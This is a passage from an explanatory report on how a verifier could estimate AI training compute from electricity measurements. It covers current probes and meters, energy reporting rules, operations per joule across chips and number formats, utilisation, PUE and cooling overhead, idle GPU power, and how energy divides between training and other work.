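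A Rogowski coil is another kind of current probe. It is a long, thin coil of wire on a flexible, non-magnetic core, which a technician bends into a loop around the cable. Current in the cable creates a magnetic field around it, and a change in that field induces a voltage in the coil:

$$v = -M\,\frac{dI}{dt}, \qquad M = \mu_0\,n\,A$$

Here $I$ is the current in the cable, $n$ the number of turns per metre of coil, $A$ the cross-sectional area of each turn, and $\mu_0$ a physical constant. Because the coil goes all the way round the cable, the result hardly depends on where the cable sits inside it. The coil can also be fitted without breaking the circuit.

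The coil's voltage depends on how fast the current changes, so a steady current produces no voltage, however large it is. In a coil with 1,000 turns per metre, each with an area of 20 square millimetres, a rise of 10 amps in a microsecond produces about 0.25 volts. The same rise over a second produces only about 0.25 microvolts, which is easily lost in noise.

An electronic circuit can add up the voltage over time to recover the shape of the current, but only relative to an unknown starting value:

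$$I(t) = I(0) - \frac{1}{M}\int_0^t v\,dt'$$

Small errors in $v$ also accumulate in that sum, so makers filter out the slowest changes. Engineers call a probe with such a filter AC-coupled.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used an AC-coupled Rogowski probe on the supply cable of an H200. The probe responds to changes in current at frequencies from 34 Hz to 30 MHz, and they recorded its output 10 million times per second. If the filter that blocks lower frequencies is a simple one, the probe's output falls by about 63% in the 5 milliseconds after a sudden step in current, even though the current stays at its new level.

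The probe therefore can't measure total energy on a DC cable, because it loses the average current. At a constant voltage, energy is voltage times average current times time. Suppose one chip on a 12-volt cable switches rapidly between 20 and 30 amps, spending equal time at each, and another switches between 40 and 50 amps in the same rhythm. The probe gives identical traces, but the first chip uses 300 watts on average and the second 540. Gargiulo and Kulp wanted the pattern of changes rather than the total, because they were trying to recognise the type of work.

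This limitation applies only to DC. Grid current changes constantly, completing 50 or 60 cycles a second, so a Rogowski coil on an AC cable can measure it. Combined with voltage readings, the coil's measurements give the energy supplied to a rack or a building.

### Racks and buildings

The units that distribute power inside a rack often already have meters. Some are accurate to 1%, which is good enough for billing, according to *Evaluating the Energy Measurements of the IBM POWER9 On-Chip Controller*. In a demonstration described in *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026), the cloud company Nebius supplied rack readings at 20-second and one-minute intervals. The researchers used them to check nvidia-smi's power readings and to model the power used by everything else in the rack, such as processors, storage and network equipment.

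Other rack readings come from the power supplies, and these can be biased. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) compared them with readings from an oscilloscope on the rack's input and from sensors on the distribution panels, and found that the power supplies systematically read too high. This bias doesn't cancel out over thousands of racks, so an honest operator would have to account for energy it never used. A verifier can correct for the bias by comparing the racks' readings with those from the panel that feeds them.

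A crude reading from a rack or server meter is often enough to count the hours when chips were active, because it only has to show whether a server was working hard or idle.

The utility already has a billing meter at the grid connection. The operator doesn't own this meter, and using its records requires no new equipment. International standards for meters on large supplies include classes with a nominal error of 0.2% or 0.5%. An error of 0.5% on a 100-megawatt supply is 500 kilowatts, enough to run about 700 GPUs at 700 watts each. The transformers that scale down the current and voltage for the meter add some further error. The meter registers only electricity from the grid, so on-site generators need their own meters.

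### A few meters or thousands

Baker and colleagues write that a verifier could measure a whole data centre with a few standard electricity meters, while measuring individual chips precisely might take thousands of specially made devices. Metering the whole data centre does not require any changes to the servers.

Subtracting the energy used by everything except the chips can easily add more error than the meter does. Suppose the AI chips use 60% of a building's electricity and the verifier knows the other 40% only to within a tenth of its value. The uncertainty is then 4% of the building's total, or nearly 7% of the chips' share, even if the building meter is perfect. An uncalibrated sensor on the chip, with an error of about 5%, would give a slightly better estimate, if the verifier could trust it.

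Rack meters measure electricity at a point between the chip and the grid connection. A rack of NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 system holds 72 GPUs, so about 140 rack meters could cover 10,000 of them. Their readings would include the processors, switches and any fans inside the racks, but not the building's cooling plant.

Operators also worry more about meters close to the chips, partly because fast readings can expose secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier research that recovered the structure and even the parameters of neural networks from physical signals. Their probe, recording continuously, would produce 36 billion readings an hour, compared with four from a utility meter that stores a total every 15 minutes. Operators also have to worry that the devices could be used to spy on their equipment or sabotage it.

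Baker and colleagues borrow several safeguards from nuclear inspections. Inspectors would read the meters' logs on site under the owner's supervision, and the owner could take apart a random sample of the devices to look for hidden functions. To protect the verifier, the meters would sit in cases that reveal tampering and take readings too often or too unpredictably for the operator to lower its power use just before each one.

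### Records that already exist

Utility bills are the oldest record of a data centre's electricity use, and the interval meter readings they are based on often show how demand changed through the day. Access to these records depends on local confidentiality rules. If a landlord rents space to several companies, one bill may cover them all. No bill separates the electricity used for training from that used for inference.

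The main US federal statistics are coarser still. The Energy Information Administration surveys utilities every year about their sales, but it groups customers into broad classes such as residential, commercial and industrial. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that US data centres had used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, about 4.4% of the country's electricity. It used a model built from equipment shipments and assumptions about power use, so the estimate can't serve as an independent check on how heavily the chips were used.

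State rules vary, and some address the grid rather than computing. Texas Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, covers new connections of 75 megawatts or more. It requires large customers to disclose certain backup generators, which would help a verifier look for electricity the utility doesn't supply, but it doesn't require them to report what their chips are doing.

The European Union's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive and a follow-up regulation in 2024 require data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report each year. The first reports were due in September 2024, and later ones are due each May. Each report includes the site's total energy use and the share used by computing equipment. The directive exempts sites that serve only defence or civil protection. The public sees only combined figures, not those of individual sites.

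An annual total for a site doesn't show how much electricity individual models used, and the size limit excludes sites that could still train a large model. Equipment drawing just under 500 kilowatts all year would use almost 4.4 gigawatt-hours. At 1 pJ per operation, that is enough for about $1.6 \times 10^{25}$ operations, more than the AI Act's threshold of $10^{25}$.

The EU's AI Act requires energy documentation for each model rather than each building. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to document the computation used in training and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. Developers of models that were already on the market have until August 2027. They must provide the documentation to the EU's AI Office and national authorities on request, though some open-source models are exempt. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025,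 includes a form with a separate entry for training energy in megawatt-hours.

That is much closer to what a verifier wants, but the figure comes from the developer. If the energy use is unknown, the Act also lets the developer estimate it from the computational resources used. The energy figure may then just be the declared compute converted into different units, in which case comparing the two would always show agreement.

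## How many operations does a joule buy on different chips and at different precisions?

However accurate a meter is, its reading is in joules, and the verifier still has to know how many operations the chips in the building get from each one. The quickest estimate comes from the makers' datasheets: divide a chip's peak speed by its rated power, which is the maximum sustained power for which the maker designs the cooling. NVIDIA lists the A100 at 312 trillion operations per second (312 TFLOP/s) in BF16, a 16-bit format common in training, and at 400 watts. A watt is a joule per second, so the seconds cancel:

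$$\frac{312 \times 10^{12}\ \text{FLOP/s}}{400\ \text{J/s}} = 0.78 \times 10^{12}\ \text{FLOP per joule}$$

That is 0.78 trillion operations per joule, or about 1.3 pJ per operation.

The table repeats this division for other chips. Each cell shows the peak in TFLOP/s, followed by trillions of operations per joule. The V100 figures come from NVIDIA (2019), the H100 figures from a later NVIDIA datasheet, and the figures for the two versions of the B200 from NVIDIA (2026). NVIDIA still describes the specifications of Rubin, its newest generation, as preliminary. Google's documentation for its TPU v4 gives the highest measured power instead of a power rating. The Ascend 910 row uses the figures Huawei announced in 2019.

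| Chip | Power | FP32 | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA V100 (SXM2) | 300 W | 15.7 → 0.05 | 125 → 0.42 | – | – |
| Huawei Ascend 910 | 310 W | – | 256 → 0.83 | 512 → 1.65 (INT8) | – |
| NVIDIA A100 (SXM) | 400 W | 19.5 → 0.05 | 312 → 0.78 | 624 → 1.56 (INT8) | – |
| Google TPU v4 | 192 W | – | 275 → 1.43 | 275 → 1.43 (INT8) | – |
| NVIDIA H100 (SXM) | 700 W | 67 → 0.10 | 989 → 1.41 | 1,979 → 2.83 (FP8) | – |
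| NVIDIA B200 | 1,000 W | 75 → 0.08 | 2,250 → 2.25 | 4,500 → 4.50 (FP8) | 9,000 → 9.00 |
| NVIDIA B200 in a GB200 | 1,200 W | 80 → 0.07 | 2,500 → 2.08 | 5,000 → 4.17 (FP8) | 10,000 → 8.33 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 1,800 W | 130 → 0.07 | 4,000 → 2.22 | 17,500 → 9.72 (FP8) | 35,000 → 19.4 |

The 1,800 watts for Rubin is the least certain power figure, because NVIDIA gives it only as an assumption behind its performance projections for a four-GPU system. If it is right, Rubin gets no more 16-bit operations from a joule than the B200 does, and all of its advantage comes from shorter formats. That advantage does not extend to INT8, where Rubin's peak is only 250 trillion operations per second, well under half the A100's, because NVIDIA has put the circuits into FP8 and FP4 instead.

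### Traps in the datasheets

Many advertised peaks are twice what a training run could reach. From the A100 onwards, NVIDIA's tensor cores can skip half the multiplications when two of every four neighbouring parameters are zero, and the company's "sparse" peaks count the skipped operations as if the chip had done them. Training normally uses dense matrices, which lack this pattern, so the table has only dense peaks. A verifier who used a sparse peak by mistake would double the estimate of how many operations a given amount of electricity could have powered.

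It is easy to compare a dense figure with a sparse one by mistake. NVIDIA's page for eight-GPU servers lists the Rubin version at 32,000 TFLOP/s in BF16 and the B200 version at 36,000, which makes the newer chip look slower. According to the footnotes, the Rubin figure is dense and the B200 figure is sparse. The B200 server's dense figure is 18,000. The dense peak isn't always half the sparse one, though. For the B300, the same page gives 144,000 TFLOP/s sparse and 108,000 dense in FP4.

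The power figure can also cover more than one chip. NVIDIA sells the B200 in a module called the GB200, which holds two GPUs and a CPU. According to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's full-spec Blackwell B200 AI GPU uses 1200W of power*, the module takes 2,700 watts, or 1,350 per GPU. Dividing a GPU's 16-bit throughput by 1,350 watts instead of its own 1,200 gives 1.85 trillion operations per joule instead of 2.08 trillion. Either figure works if it covers the same hardware as the electricity meter, but applying the GPU-only figure to a reading for the whole module overstates the number of operations.

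Versions of a chip with the same name can differ by more than that. The H100 also comes as a plug-in card with a peak of about 757 TFLOP/s in 16-bit formats and a limit of 350 watts, or 2.16 trillion operations per joule, about 50% better than the version in the table. NVIDIA lists the same peak, 312 TFLOP/s, for four versions of the A100 with power limits from 250 to 400 watts. The peak is calculated from the number of arithmetic units and their highest clock speed, and the manufacturer doesn't have to show that the chip can sustain it within its power limit.

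A chip can do more operations per joule than its datasheet ratio suggests. In 64-bit arithmetic, the A100's datasheet ratio is 0.049 trillion operations per joule, but the A100s that Bhalachandra and colleagues tested reached 0.081 trillion when all the numbers were the same. A verifier who wants an upper limit on hidden work therefore has to assume a ratio higher than the datasheet's.

NVIDIA projects that a rack of GB200s will deliver 25 times the performance of air-cooled H100s for the same power, but that projection is for answering users of a very large model within a strict time limit. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a report from the US electricity research institute EPRI, argues that peak speeds are the right comparison for large training runs because developers optimise those runs so heavily. By that standard, the gain is about 1.5-fold in the same format, or threefold if the developer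 also moves from FP8 to FP4.

### Utilisation

Real training falls well short of the peak. Chips wait for data from memory or from each other, and some steps use slower circuits. Utilisation is the rate of operations achieved, as a share of the peak, and it comes in two versions depending on which operations one counts:

$$\text{MFU} = \frac{\text{model operations per second}}{\text{peak operations per second}} \qquad \text{HFU} = \frac{\text{hardware operations per second}}{\text{peak operations per second}}$$

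MFU stands for model FLOPs utilisation and HFU for hardware FLOPs utilisation. If the chips repeat the whole forward pass, an MFU of 40% corresponds to an HFU of 53%. Developers usually publish MFU because it measures how fast the model is training, but an estimate based on electricity requires HFU.

The period matters too. Kimpson and colleagues define utilisation over a whole observation window, as the declared operations divided by the number the machine could have done in that time in the declared format. Crashes, restarts and idle weekends all lower it. A published MFU often describes steady training only, in which case the average over a three-month run would be lower. (The "GPU utilisation" percentage in nvidia-smi is something else. It is the share of time in which the chip was running any program at all, so it can read 100% while most of the arithmetic units are waiting.)

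Recent reports put training at very roughly a third to a half of the 16-bit peak:

- Meta, announcing its Llama 4 models in April 2025, reported 390 TFLOP/s per GPU while training the largest of them in FP8 on 32,000 GPUs. If those were H100s, that is 39% of the BF16 peak but only 20% of the FP8 peak.
- DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model, from December 2024, gives 2.66 million GPU-hours for the main training run on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters active for each token. The standard formula makes that $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, or about 343 TFLOP/s per GPU. DeepSeek used the H800, an export version of the H100 with the same 16-bit and 8-bit peaks, so the run reached 35% of the BF16 peak and 17% of the FP8 peak.
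- Huawei reported in 2025 that it had reached an MFU of 30% with Pangu Ultra MoE on about 6,000 of its Ascend chips, and over 50% with Pangu Ultra on 8,192 of them. The first is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parameters and so needs more communication between chips. The second sends every token through all of them.

Even large multiplications run on their own fall short of a chip's peak throughput. When Tao and colleagues pushed B300s to their power limit, the chips reached 52% to 61% of their dense BF16 peak and half that share of their FP8 peak.

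Low utilisation also reduces operations per joule, because a chip's baseline power doesn't fall with its workload. If an H100 draws 600 watts at 40% utilisation and 450 watts at 20%, it performs 0.66 trillion operations per joule at 40% and 0.44 trillion at 20%, compared with 1.41 trillion on the datasheet. Halving utilisation cuts power by only a quarter in this example, so each operation uses 50% more energy.

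A verifier could try to estimate what utilisation a given job should reach on a given cluster, and how much power it should then draw. Baker and colleagues list this among the unsolved research problems. Without that estimate, the verifier would struggle to tell whether an operator who reports low utilisation has inefficient software or is using the spare capacity for something else.

### When the chips or the format are unknown

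At the datasheet ratios, one gigawatt-hour pays for:

- $2.8 \times 10^{24}$ operations on A100s in BF16
- $5.1 \times 10^{24}$ on H100s in BF16
- $1.0 \times 10^{25}$ on H100s in FP8
- $7.0 \times 10^{25}$ on Rubin GPUs in FP4.

The range is 25-fold, and the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ operations falls in the middle of it. An inspector who can see which chips are in the building can reduce the uncertainty, but the operator chooses the number format in software. On Rubin, the FP4 peak is almost nine times the BF16 peak.

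The average for a building with several types of chip should be weighted by the electricity each type uses, not by the number of chips, so a few efficient chips can raise it substantially. If a verifier believes that a building contains only H100s running in BF16, but a quarter of the electricity goes to B200s running in FP4, the true average is $0.75 \times 1.41 + 0.25 \times 9.00$, or 3.3 trillion operations per joule. That is 2.3 times what the verifier assumed, and the B200s perform more than two-thirds of the operations. Records of chip deliveries would help the verifier more here than a more accurate electricity meter.

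### Cheaper operations, but not equally more training

The B200's peak speed doubles each time the number of bits is halved. A training run speeds up less, because only the large multiplications move to the shorter format while other steps stay in 16 or 32 bits. If the multiplications take 80% of the time in BF16, doubling their speed cuts the run to 60% of its original length, a speed-up of 1.67 times. Quadrupling their speed in FP4 gives a speed-up of 2.5 times. Converting numbers between formats takes some additional time. Meta's and DeepSeek's figures fit this pattern. Both companies trained in FP8 and got fewer operations per second from each chip than its BF16 peak.

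Lower precision can also make training less effective. Rounding errors build up, so the developer may have to train on more data to get an equally good model. If an FP8 run needed 5% more tokens, a 1.67-fold gain in operations per joule would amount to a 1.59-fold gain in useful training per joule. EPRI likewise says that 8-bit training could double efficiency in theory, but that worse training performance or lower utilisation may offset part of the gain.

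The legal compute thresholds in the US order and the EU's Act do not distinguish between longer and shorter number formats, so an FP4 operation counts as much as an FP32 one, though it uses a small fraction of the electricity. Kimpson and colleagues also count operations equally regardless of format.

Even that convention is ambiguous. Rubin does 130 TFLOP/s of ordinary FP32 arithmetic, but NVIDIA also lists 400 TFLOP/s for FP32 matrix multiplication in which the tensor cores emulate each FP32 operation with several lower-precision ones. The total for the same joules depends on whether the emulated operations or the ones the tensor cores execute are counted, so a treaty would have to specify which to count.

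### A $10^{26}$ FLOP run in chips and megawatts

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with $10^{26}$ model operations in 100 days on H100s, in BF16, at 40% MFU.

1. One hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the cluster must sustain $1.16 \times 10^{19}$ operations per second.
2. Each H100 contributes 40% of 989 TFLOP/s, or 396 TFLOP/s.
3. The developer therefore needs about 29,000 chips.
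4. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip for the whole facility, twice the chip's rated power, the site draws 41 megawatts.
5. Over 2,400 hours, that comes to 98 gigawatt-hours.

The 1.4 kilowatts is a reasonable assumption. EPRI puts the peak capacity of xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis at about 150 megawatts when it held 100,000 H100s, or 1.5 kilowatts each, and notes that data centres don't usually draw their full capacity around the clock. The resulting energy use is 3.5 times the 28 gigawatt-hours that the same number of operations would take at 1 pJ per operation with no overhead.

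NVIDIA says a 100-megawatt facility can hold 40,000 Rubin GPUs, which is 2.5 kilowatts each. The table shows the same run on both chips. It includes FP8 at 20% of peak, which is close to what the Meta and DeepSeek figures imply, and at 40%, in case software for the newer chips improves.

| Chip, format and MFU | Chips | Site power | Energy over 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, BF16, 40% | 29,000 | 41 MW | 98 GWh |
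| Rubin, BF16, 40% | 7,200 | 18 MW | 43 GWh |
| Rubin, FP8, 20% | 3,300 | 8.3 MW | 20 GWh |
| Rubin, FP8, 40% | 1,650 | 4.1 MW | 9.9 GWh |

All four runs do the same number of model operations, but the last needs a tenth of the electricity of the first. None would reach the 75 megawatts at which the Texas law on large grid connections applies. If the developer took 200 days instead of 100, each run would need half as many chips and half the power, but about the same energy. A developer could therefore stay under a limit on a site's power more easily than a limit on its total energy.

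### Efficiency over time

EPRI reports that operations per joule rose by 40% a year (confidence interval 30% to 60%) across nine widely used AI chips released since 2019. It also cites Hobbhahn and colleagues (2023), who found a rise of 26% a year across 47 GPUs from 2010 to 2023. The larger set gives a more precise figure, but it includes many chips that nobody would choose for a frontier model. Gains between recent chips vary too much to favor either estimate. EPRI calculates a 62% gain from the H100 to the B200 (59% by the table's figures), or 27% a year over two years, and reports that Google's TPU v6 is 67% more efficient than the v5e, which came out just over a year earlier.

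Part of the disagreement is about which number formats to compare. From the V100 in 2017 to the B200 in late 2024, 16-bit operations per joule grew by about 27% a year. Comparing the V100's 16-bit figure with the B200's 4-bit figure gives growth of about 55% a year. According to NVIDIA's preliminary numbers, the 16-bit figure has stayed flat since the B200, while the FP8 and FP4 figures have more than doubled. A trend fitted to 16-bit peaks would miss most of what the newest chips can do.

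EPRI's forecasts assume that efficiency improves by 33% a year in the low case. The high case adds a doubling over five years from a switch to 8-bit training, which raises the rate to 52% a year. EPRI does not expect efficiency to reach its physical limits for at least another decade.

At these rates, a fixed limit on electricity allows more computation every year. Suppose a treaty set the limit at 98 gigawatt-hours, the electricity needed for $10^{26}$ operations on H100s. After five years of improvement at 33% a year, the same electricity would be enough for $4.2 \times 10^{26}$ operations, and at 52% for $8.1 \times 10^{26}$. To keep covering runs of $10^{26}$ operations, the limit would have to fall to between 12 and 24 gigawatt-hours, and many more ordinary data centres use that much than use 98. The alternative is to write the limit in operations and have a technical body update the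 conversion factor for each new chip, but the treaty would then depend on manufacturers' specifications and be open to disputes about number formats.

EPRI estimates that training xAI's Grok 3 took about 20 times as much compute as training GPT-4 had two years earlier, but the cluster drew only about seven times as much power (150 megawatts versus 22). Longer training runs and better chips each explain part of the difference.

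Better algorithms widen the gap further. Ho and colleagues (2024), also cited by EPRI, estimate that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance has fallen by about two-thirds each year over the past decade. This weakens limits on operations as well as limits on electricity. With chips also improving by 33% a year, the electricity needed to reach a given level of performance falls by about three-quarters a year.

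## How much of a data centre's electricity goes to things other than training?

In the example of a $10^{26}$ FLOP run, site power was assumed to be 1.4 kilowatts for each 700-watt H100, so at least half of the electricity went to other equipment. The chips were also assumed to do nothing but that one training run. A verifier who starts from the building's meter has to subtract the electricity used by the other equipment and the electricity the chips used for other work, and the first is much easier to measure.

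### From the building meter to the racks

The transformers, backup batteries and converters that supply the chips lose some electricity as heat. *From Chips to Grids*, interface's 2026 study of the energy needs of AI data centres in Europe, puts these losses at 8–11% of total power in conventional data centres. According to the study, losses are likely to be higher in AI clusters because their racks draw much more current.

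According to interface, cooling takes as little as 7% of total power at the most efficient large operators and up to about 40% in air-cooled buildings. Lighting and offices also use some electricity, but interface does not list them among the main loads.

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) combines all of this overhead in one ratio:

$$\text{PUE} = \frac{\text{total energy used by the facility}}{\text{energy used by its computing equipment}}$$

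Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the total energy a data centre uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses over the same period. Computing equipment includes storage, network switches and ordinary servers as well as AI chips. A data centre where all the electricity went to computing equipment would have a PUE of 1.

interface gives typical PUEs of 1.4 to 1.8 for air cooling and 1.05 to 1.15 for good liquid cooling. Of every megawatt-hour at the building meter, 560 to 710 kWh then reaches the computing equipment with air cooling, and 870 to 950 kWh with liquid. A PUE of 1.05 leaves less than 5% for all overhead, which is less than the conversion losses alone in a conventional building. One reason this is possible is that some of the conversion happens inside the servers, where PUE counts the loss as computing.

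### Why a yearly PUE can be wrong for a month

Operators usually quote PUE as a yearly average, but a 100-day training run may fall mostly in summer. At Meta's 150-megawatt site, described in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, each main switchboard supplies about 3 megawatts. Meta planned 2.7 megawatts of this for computing and 0.3 for cooling and other mechanical equipment. In summer the mechanical load rose and could briefly exceed the planned 0.3 megawatts.

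Suppose a site has a yearly PUE of 1.2, but 1.3 in July and 1.1 in January, and it uses 10 GWh in each of those months. Dividing by the yearly figure gives 8.3 GWh of computing for each month. The true amounts are 7.7 GWh in July and 9.1 GWh in January, so the estimate is 8% too high in July and 8% too low in January.

PUE also tends to rise when the computers are less busy, because part of the overhead stays the same. If 50 megawatts of computing needs 10 megawatts of overhead, the PUE is 1.2. If computing then falls by half but overhead falls by only a quarter, the PUE becomes 1.3. The ratio is even less reliable over a single hour, since pumps and chillers keep running for minutes to hours after the chips slow down.

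### How liquid cooling moves the boundary

A fan inside a server draws power from the server's own supply, so it counts as computing equipment in the PUE calculation. The pumps and chillers of a liquid cooling system usually count as part of the building. Switching from fans to liquid can therefore save electricity and still make the PUE worse.

If a server draws 1,400 watts, including 130 for its fans, and the building adds 280 watts of overhead, the PUE is 1.20. If a liquid system then replaces the fans and adds 40 watts of pumping to the building's load, total power falls from 1,680 to 1,590 watts, but the PUE rises to 1.25. The effect is less clear-cut in real systems because, according to interface, liquid piped to the chips typically removes 60–80% of a server's heat, so some fans remain, and liquid cooling often lets the chillers use less power as well.

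Some equipment could be counted as either computing equipment or overhead. Meta's building has no central liquid cooling, so each rack of GPUs stands next to two racks of cooling units that transfer heat from the liquid to the air. A verifier would have to ask Meta how it counts those units.

Speakers at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) said that PUE is fairly simple to measure but that operators can manipulate it. One speaker mentioned two alternatives. IT-power usage effectiveness applies the same idea inside the server, dividing the energy that enters it by the energy that reaches its computing components. Total-power usage effectiveness is that figure multiplied by PUE. In the example, it falls from 1.32 to 1.25, correctly showing an improvement.

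### Inside the servers

Within a GPU server, a third to nearly half of the electricity goes to parts other than the GPUs. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) measured a server with two Blackwell GPUs while a language model worked through software-engineering tasks. The server drew 1,406 watts on average. Some of the smaller figures are estimates.

| Part | Power | Share |
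|---|---|---|
| Two GPUs | 785 W | 56% |
| Two ordinary processors (CPUs) | 333 W | 24% |
| Fans | 133 W | 9% |
| Power conversion inside the server | 100 W | 7% |
| Memory outside the GPUs | 14 W | 1% |
| Everything else | 41 W | 3% |

Servers for large training runs usually have four or eight GPUs for every two CPUs, so the GPUs' share of the power is higher. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier measurements in which an eight-GPU H100 server peaked at 8.4 kilowatts during training. If all eight GPUs were drawing their rated 700 watts, they used two-thirds of that. *Modeling and Chasing the Energy-Efficiency Sweet Spots in Modern GPUs* (2026) attributes about 27% of server power on Alex, a university cluster, to parts that don't compute, including 6% for fans.

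The server's non-GPU parts at least draw fairly steady power. In tests by Luo and colleagues, these parts drew between about 510 and 620 watts, whether the server was generating code or answering 1 to 16 requests a second. A verifier who subtracted a flat 570 watts would have been within about 12% of the right amount. The 570-watt figure applies to only one model of server, though, so the verifier would have to repeat the test on the operator's own equipment.

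Equipment outside the GPU servers adds about 14% to the servers' power, according to interface, and networking makes up 8–10% of all computing power in large AI clusters. Storage is harder to estimate because operators rarely publish figures for it. Ordinary servers also use a lot of power when idle. *Improving the Energy Efficiency of High Throughput Computing* (2026) reports idle draws of 54% and 66% of maximum power for two such servers.

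GPUs use about 40% of a data centre's total power at peak, according to an estimate by interface. The share can be higher at newer sites. One such site, Meta's, has 83,000 GPUs and 1.8 kilowatts of capacity for each. Meta's planning favoured limiting the GPUs to 80% of their 1,200-watt maximum, which would bring their share to 53% of the site's capacity.

### Idle chips

A GPU draws power even when it has nothing to do, and the amount depends on what it did before. Kimpson and colleagues measured one A100 in five idle states. It drew 62.9 watts when cold, before any program had used it, and 96.2 watts immediately after heavy work. Over the next few readings that fell to 76.5 watts as the chip settled. An outside meter can't show which idle state a chip is in, so a verifier has to allow for the whole range. (That range also leaves room for hidden work.)

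Loading a program onto a GPU affects its electricity use even if the program does nothing. In *The Model Parking Tax*, Vadari (2026) tested three types of GPU before and after a program reserved the chip. The H100's clock speed rose from 345 to 1,980 MHz and stayed there.

| Chip | Rated power | Idle, no program | Idle, program loaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (plug-in card) | 300 W | 54 W | 80 W |
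| L40S | 350 W | 36 W | 102 W |
| H100 | 700 W | 72 W | 122 W |
| B200 | 1,000 W | – | about 220 W |

The amount of data in the GPU's memory changed its idle power by less than 1 watt, so you can't tell from idle power whether a chip is holding a large model or an almost empty program. Idle power also varies between machines. Seven H100s that sat idle with programs loaded in a working cluster averaged 146 watts, 24 watts more than the H100 in the controlled test.

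The B200 figure comes from *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* by Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), which gives the energy the chip uses during a 44-second pause. They recorded 756 GPUs in a university cluster every second for 31 days. In jobs of at least two hours, 10.7% of the energy used while a program was loaded on the GPU went to pauses of five seconds or more in which the GPU did almost no work. The share was 6% for training, 7% for inference on prepared batches of data, and 48% for models waiting to answer users. In a separate test, power was still high 34 minutes into a pause.

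How much these idle loads matter depends on how busy the data centre is. Vercellino and colleagues used measurements from real training and fine-tuning jobs, along with records of how people use clusters, to simulate a year at a site with 2,840 servers. Each server had four H100s and two CPUs, with a combined rating of 3,520 watts, and drew 420 watts when idle. The simulation left out cooling. The last column is calculated from their figures.

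| Servers in use, on average | Average power | Share of energy used by empty servers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.4 MW | 40% |
| 40% | 3.6 MW | 20% |
| 60% | 4.7 MW | 10% |
| 80% | 5.9 MW | 4% |

The site had a nominal capacity of 10 megawatts but never drew more than about 7.3, even with every server in use, because none of the jobs kept the chips near their rated power for long. In a similar simulation of a 1-megawatt inference site, power draw peaked at 80% of capacity. Multiplying a site's capacity by the hours in a year would therefore greatly overstate how much computing it does.

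### What is left of a megawatt-hour

The next table shows where 1,000 kWh goes in each of two data centres full of H100s, one with a PUE of 1.6 and the other with 1.1. It assumes that other computing equipment adds 14% to the servers' power, that GPUs use 60% of each server's power, and that each GPU draws 600 watts while working, 122 of which it would draw even when idle.

| Energy reaching | Air-cooled, PUE 1.6 | Liquid-cooled, PUE 1.1 |
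|---|---|---|
| Building meter | 1,000 kWh | 1,000 kWh |
| Computing equipment | 630 kWh | 910 kWh |
| GPU servers | 550 kWh | 800 kWh |
| GPUs | 330 kWh | 480 kWh |
| GPUs, above their idle load | 260 kWh | 380 kWh |

The arithmetic units use only part of the electricity in the last row, because moving data within the chip and to and from its memory can take most of the energy the chip uses above idle.

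How much electricity a verifier should subtract depends on the factor used to convert energy into computation. The average energy per operation includes idle power, so it applies to the energy in the GPU row, while the marginal energy per operation applies to the last row, where idle power has already been subtracted. Using the average with the last row would subtract the idle load twice and make the estimated computation about 20% too low.

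### The chips' other work

The remaining energy powered computation, but not necessarily training. According to interface, most large clusters run training and inference on the same chips, apart from a few that frontier developers reserve for training. Even the reserved clusters change use over time. A training run for a model like GPT-4 may occupy tens of thousands of GPUs for a few months, and the operator then gradually moves them to fine-tuning, testing and answering users. Training GPT-4 reportedly took about 46 GWh, or 20 megawatts for three months. If the same building drew 20 megawatts for the rest of the year, that run would account for about a quarter of its annual electricity.

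There is little good evidence on how the industry's energy use divides between training and inference. Lei and colleagues cite a projection that inference will use up to 70% of the energy in industry clusters. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) states that training and fine-tuning use most of the power in AI data centres, but gives no measurements. Both claims could be true of different data centres, so neither is a safe assumption about a particular one.

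Energy per token varies too much for a verifier to estimate inference energy from the amount of text a model produced. On the server that Luo and colleagues tested, a billion tokens would take about 260 kWh if the model answered many users at once, and 16,000 kWh if it worked on one software task at a time. Working on single software tasks uses 63 times as much energy per token because the server can't spread its overhead across users, the model has to reread a growing record of its own work, and the GPUs wait while other programs run.

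Developers also train many small models to test ideas before a large run. The power use of these small runs can look like that of any other training, and a threshold that applies to a single model may exclude them. In the university cluster, jobs shorter than two hours, which include debugging and interactive sessions, used 9% of all jobs' GPU energy. A commercial developer's share could be very different.

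When a chip fails during the main run, the developer restarts from the last saved copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and repeats the work done since. A run that saves a checkpoint every hour and fails twice a day loses half an hour each time on average, or about 4% of its time, plus the time it takes to restart. The repeated steps count as hardware operations but not as model operations. Abandoned runs can waste far more, and anyone writing a rule on training compute has to decide whether to count them.

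Many developers use existing models to write training data for new ones, which is inference done for the purpose of training. Training jobs also include some inference. For example, the fine-tuning job that Vercellino and colleagues measured paused after every 48 training steps to test the model.

Other tenants may use the same building for unrelated work. Vercellino and colleagues note that small and medium-sized data centres that rent to several companies often have little information on how much electricity each server or rack uses.

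### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning mixes training and inference. The model generates many attempts at a problem, and a program or another model scores them. The developer then adjusts the model's parameters to make the high-scoring attempts more likely, and the updated model generates new attempts.

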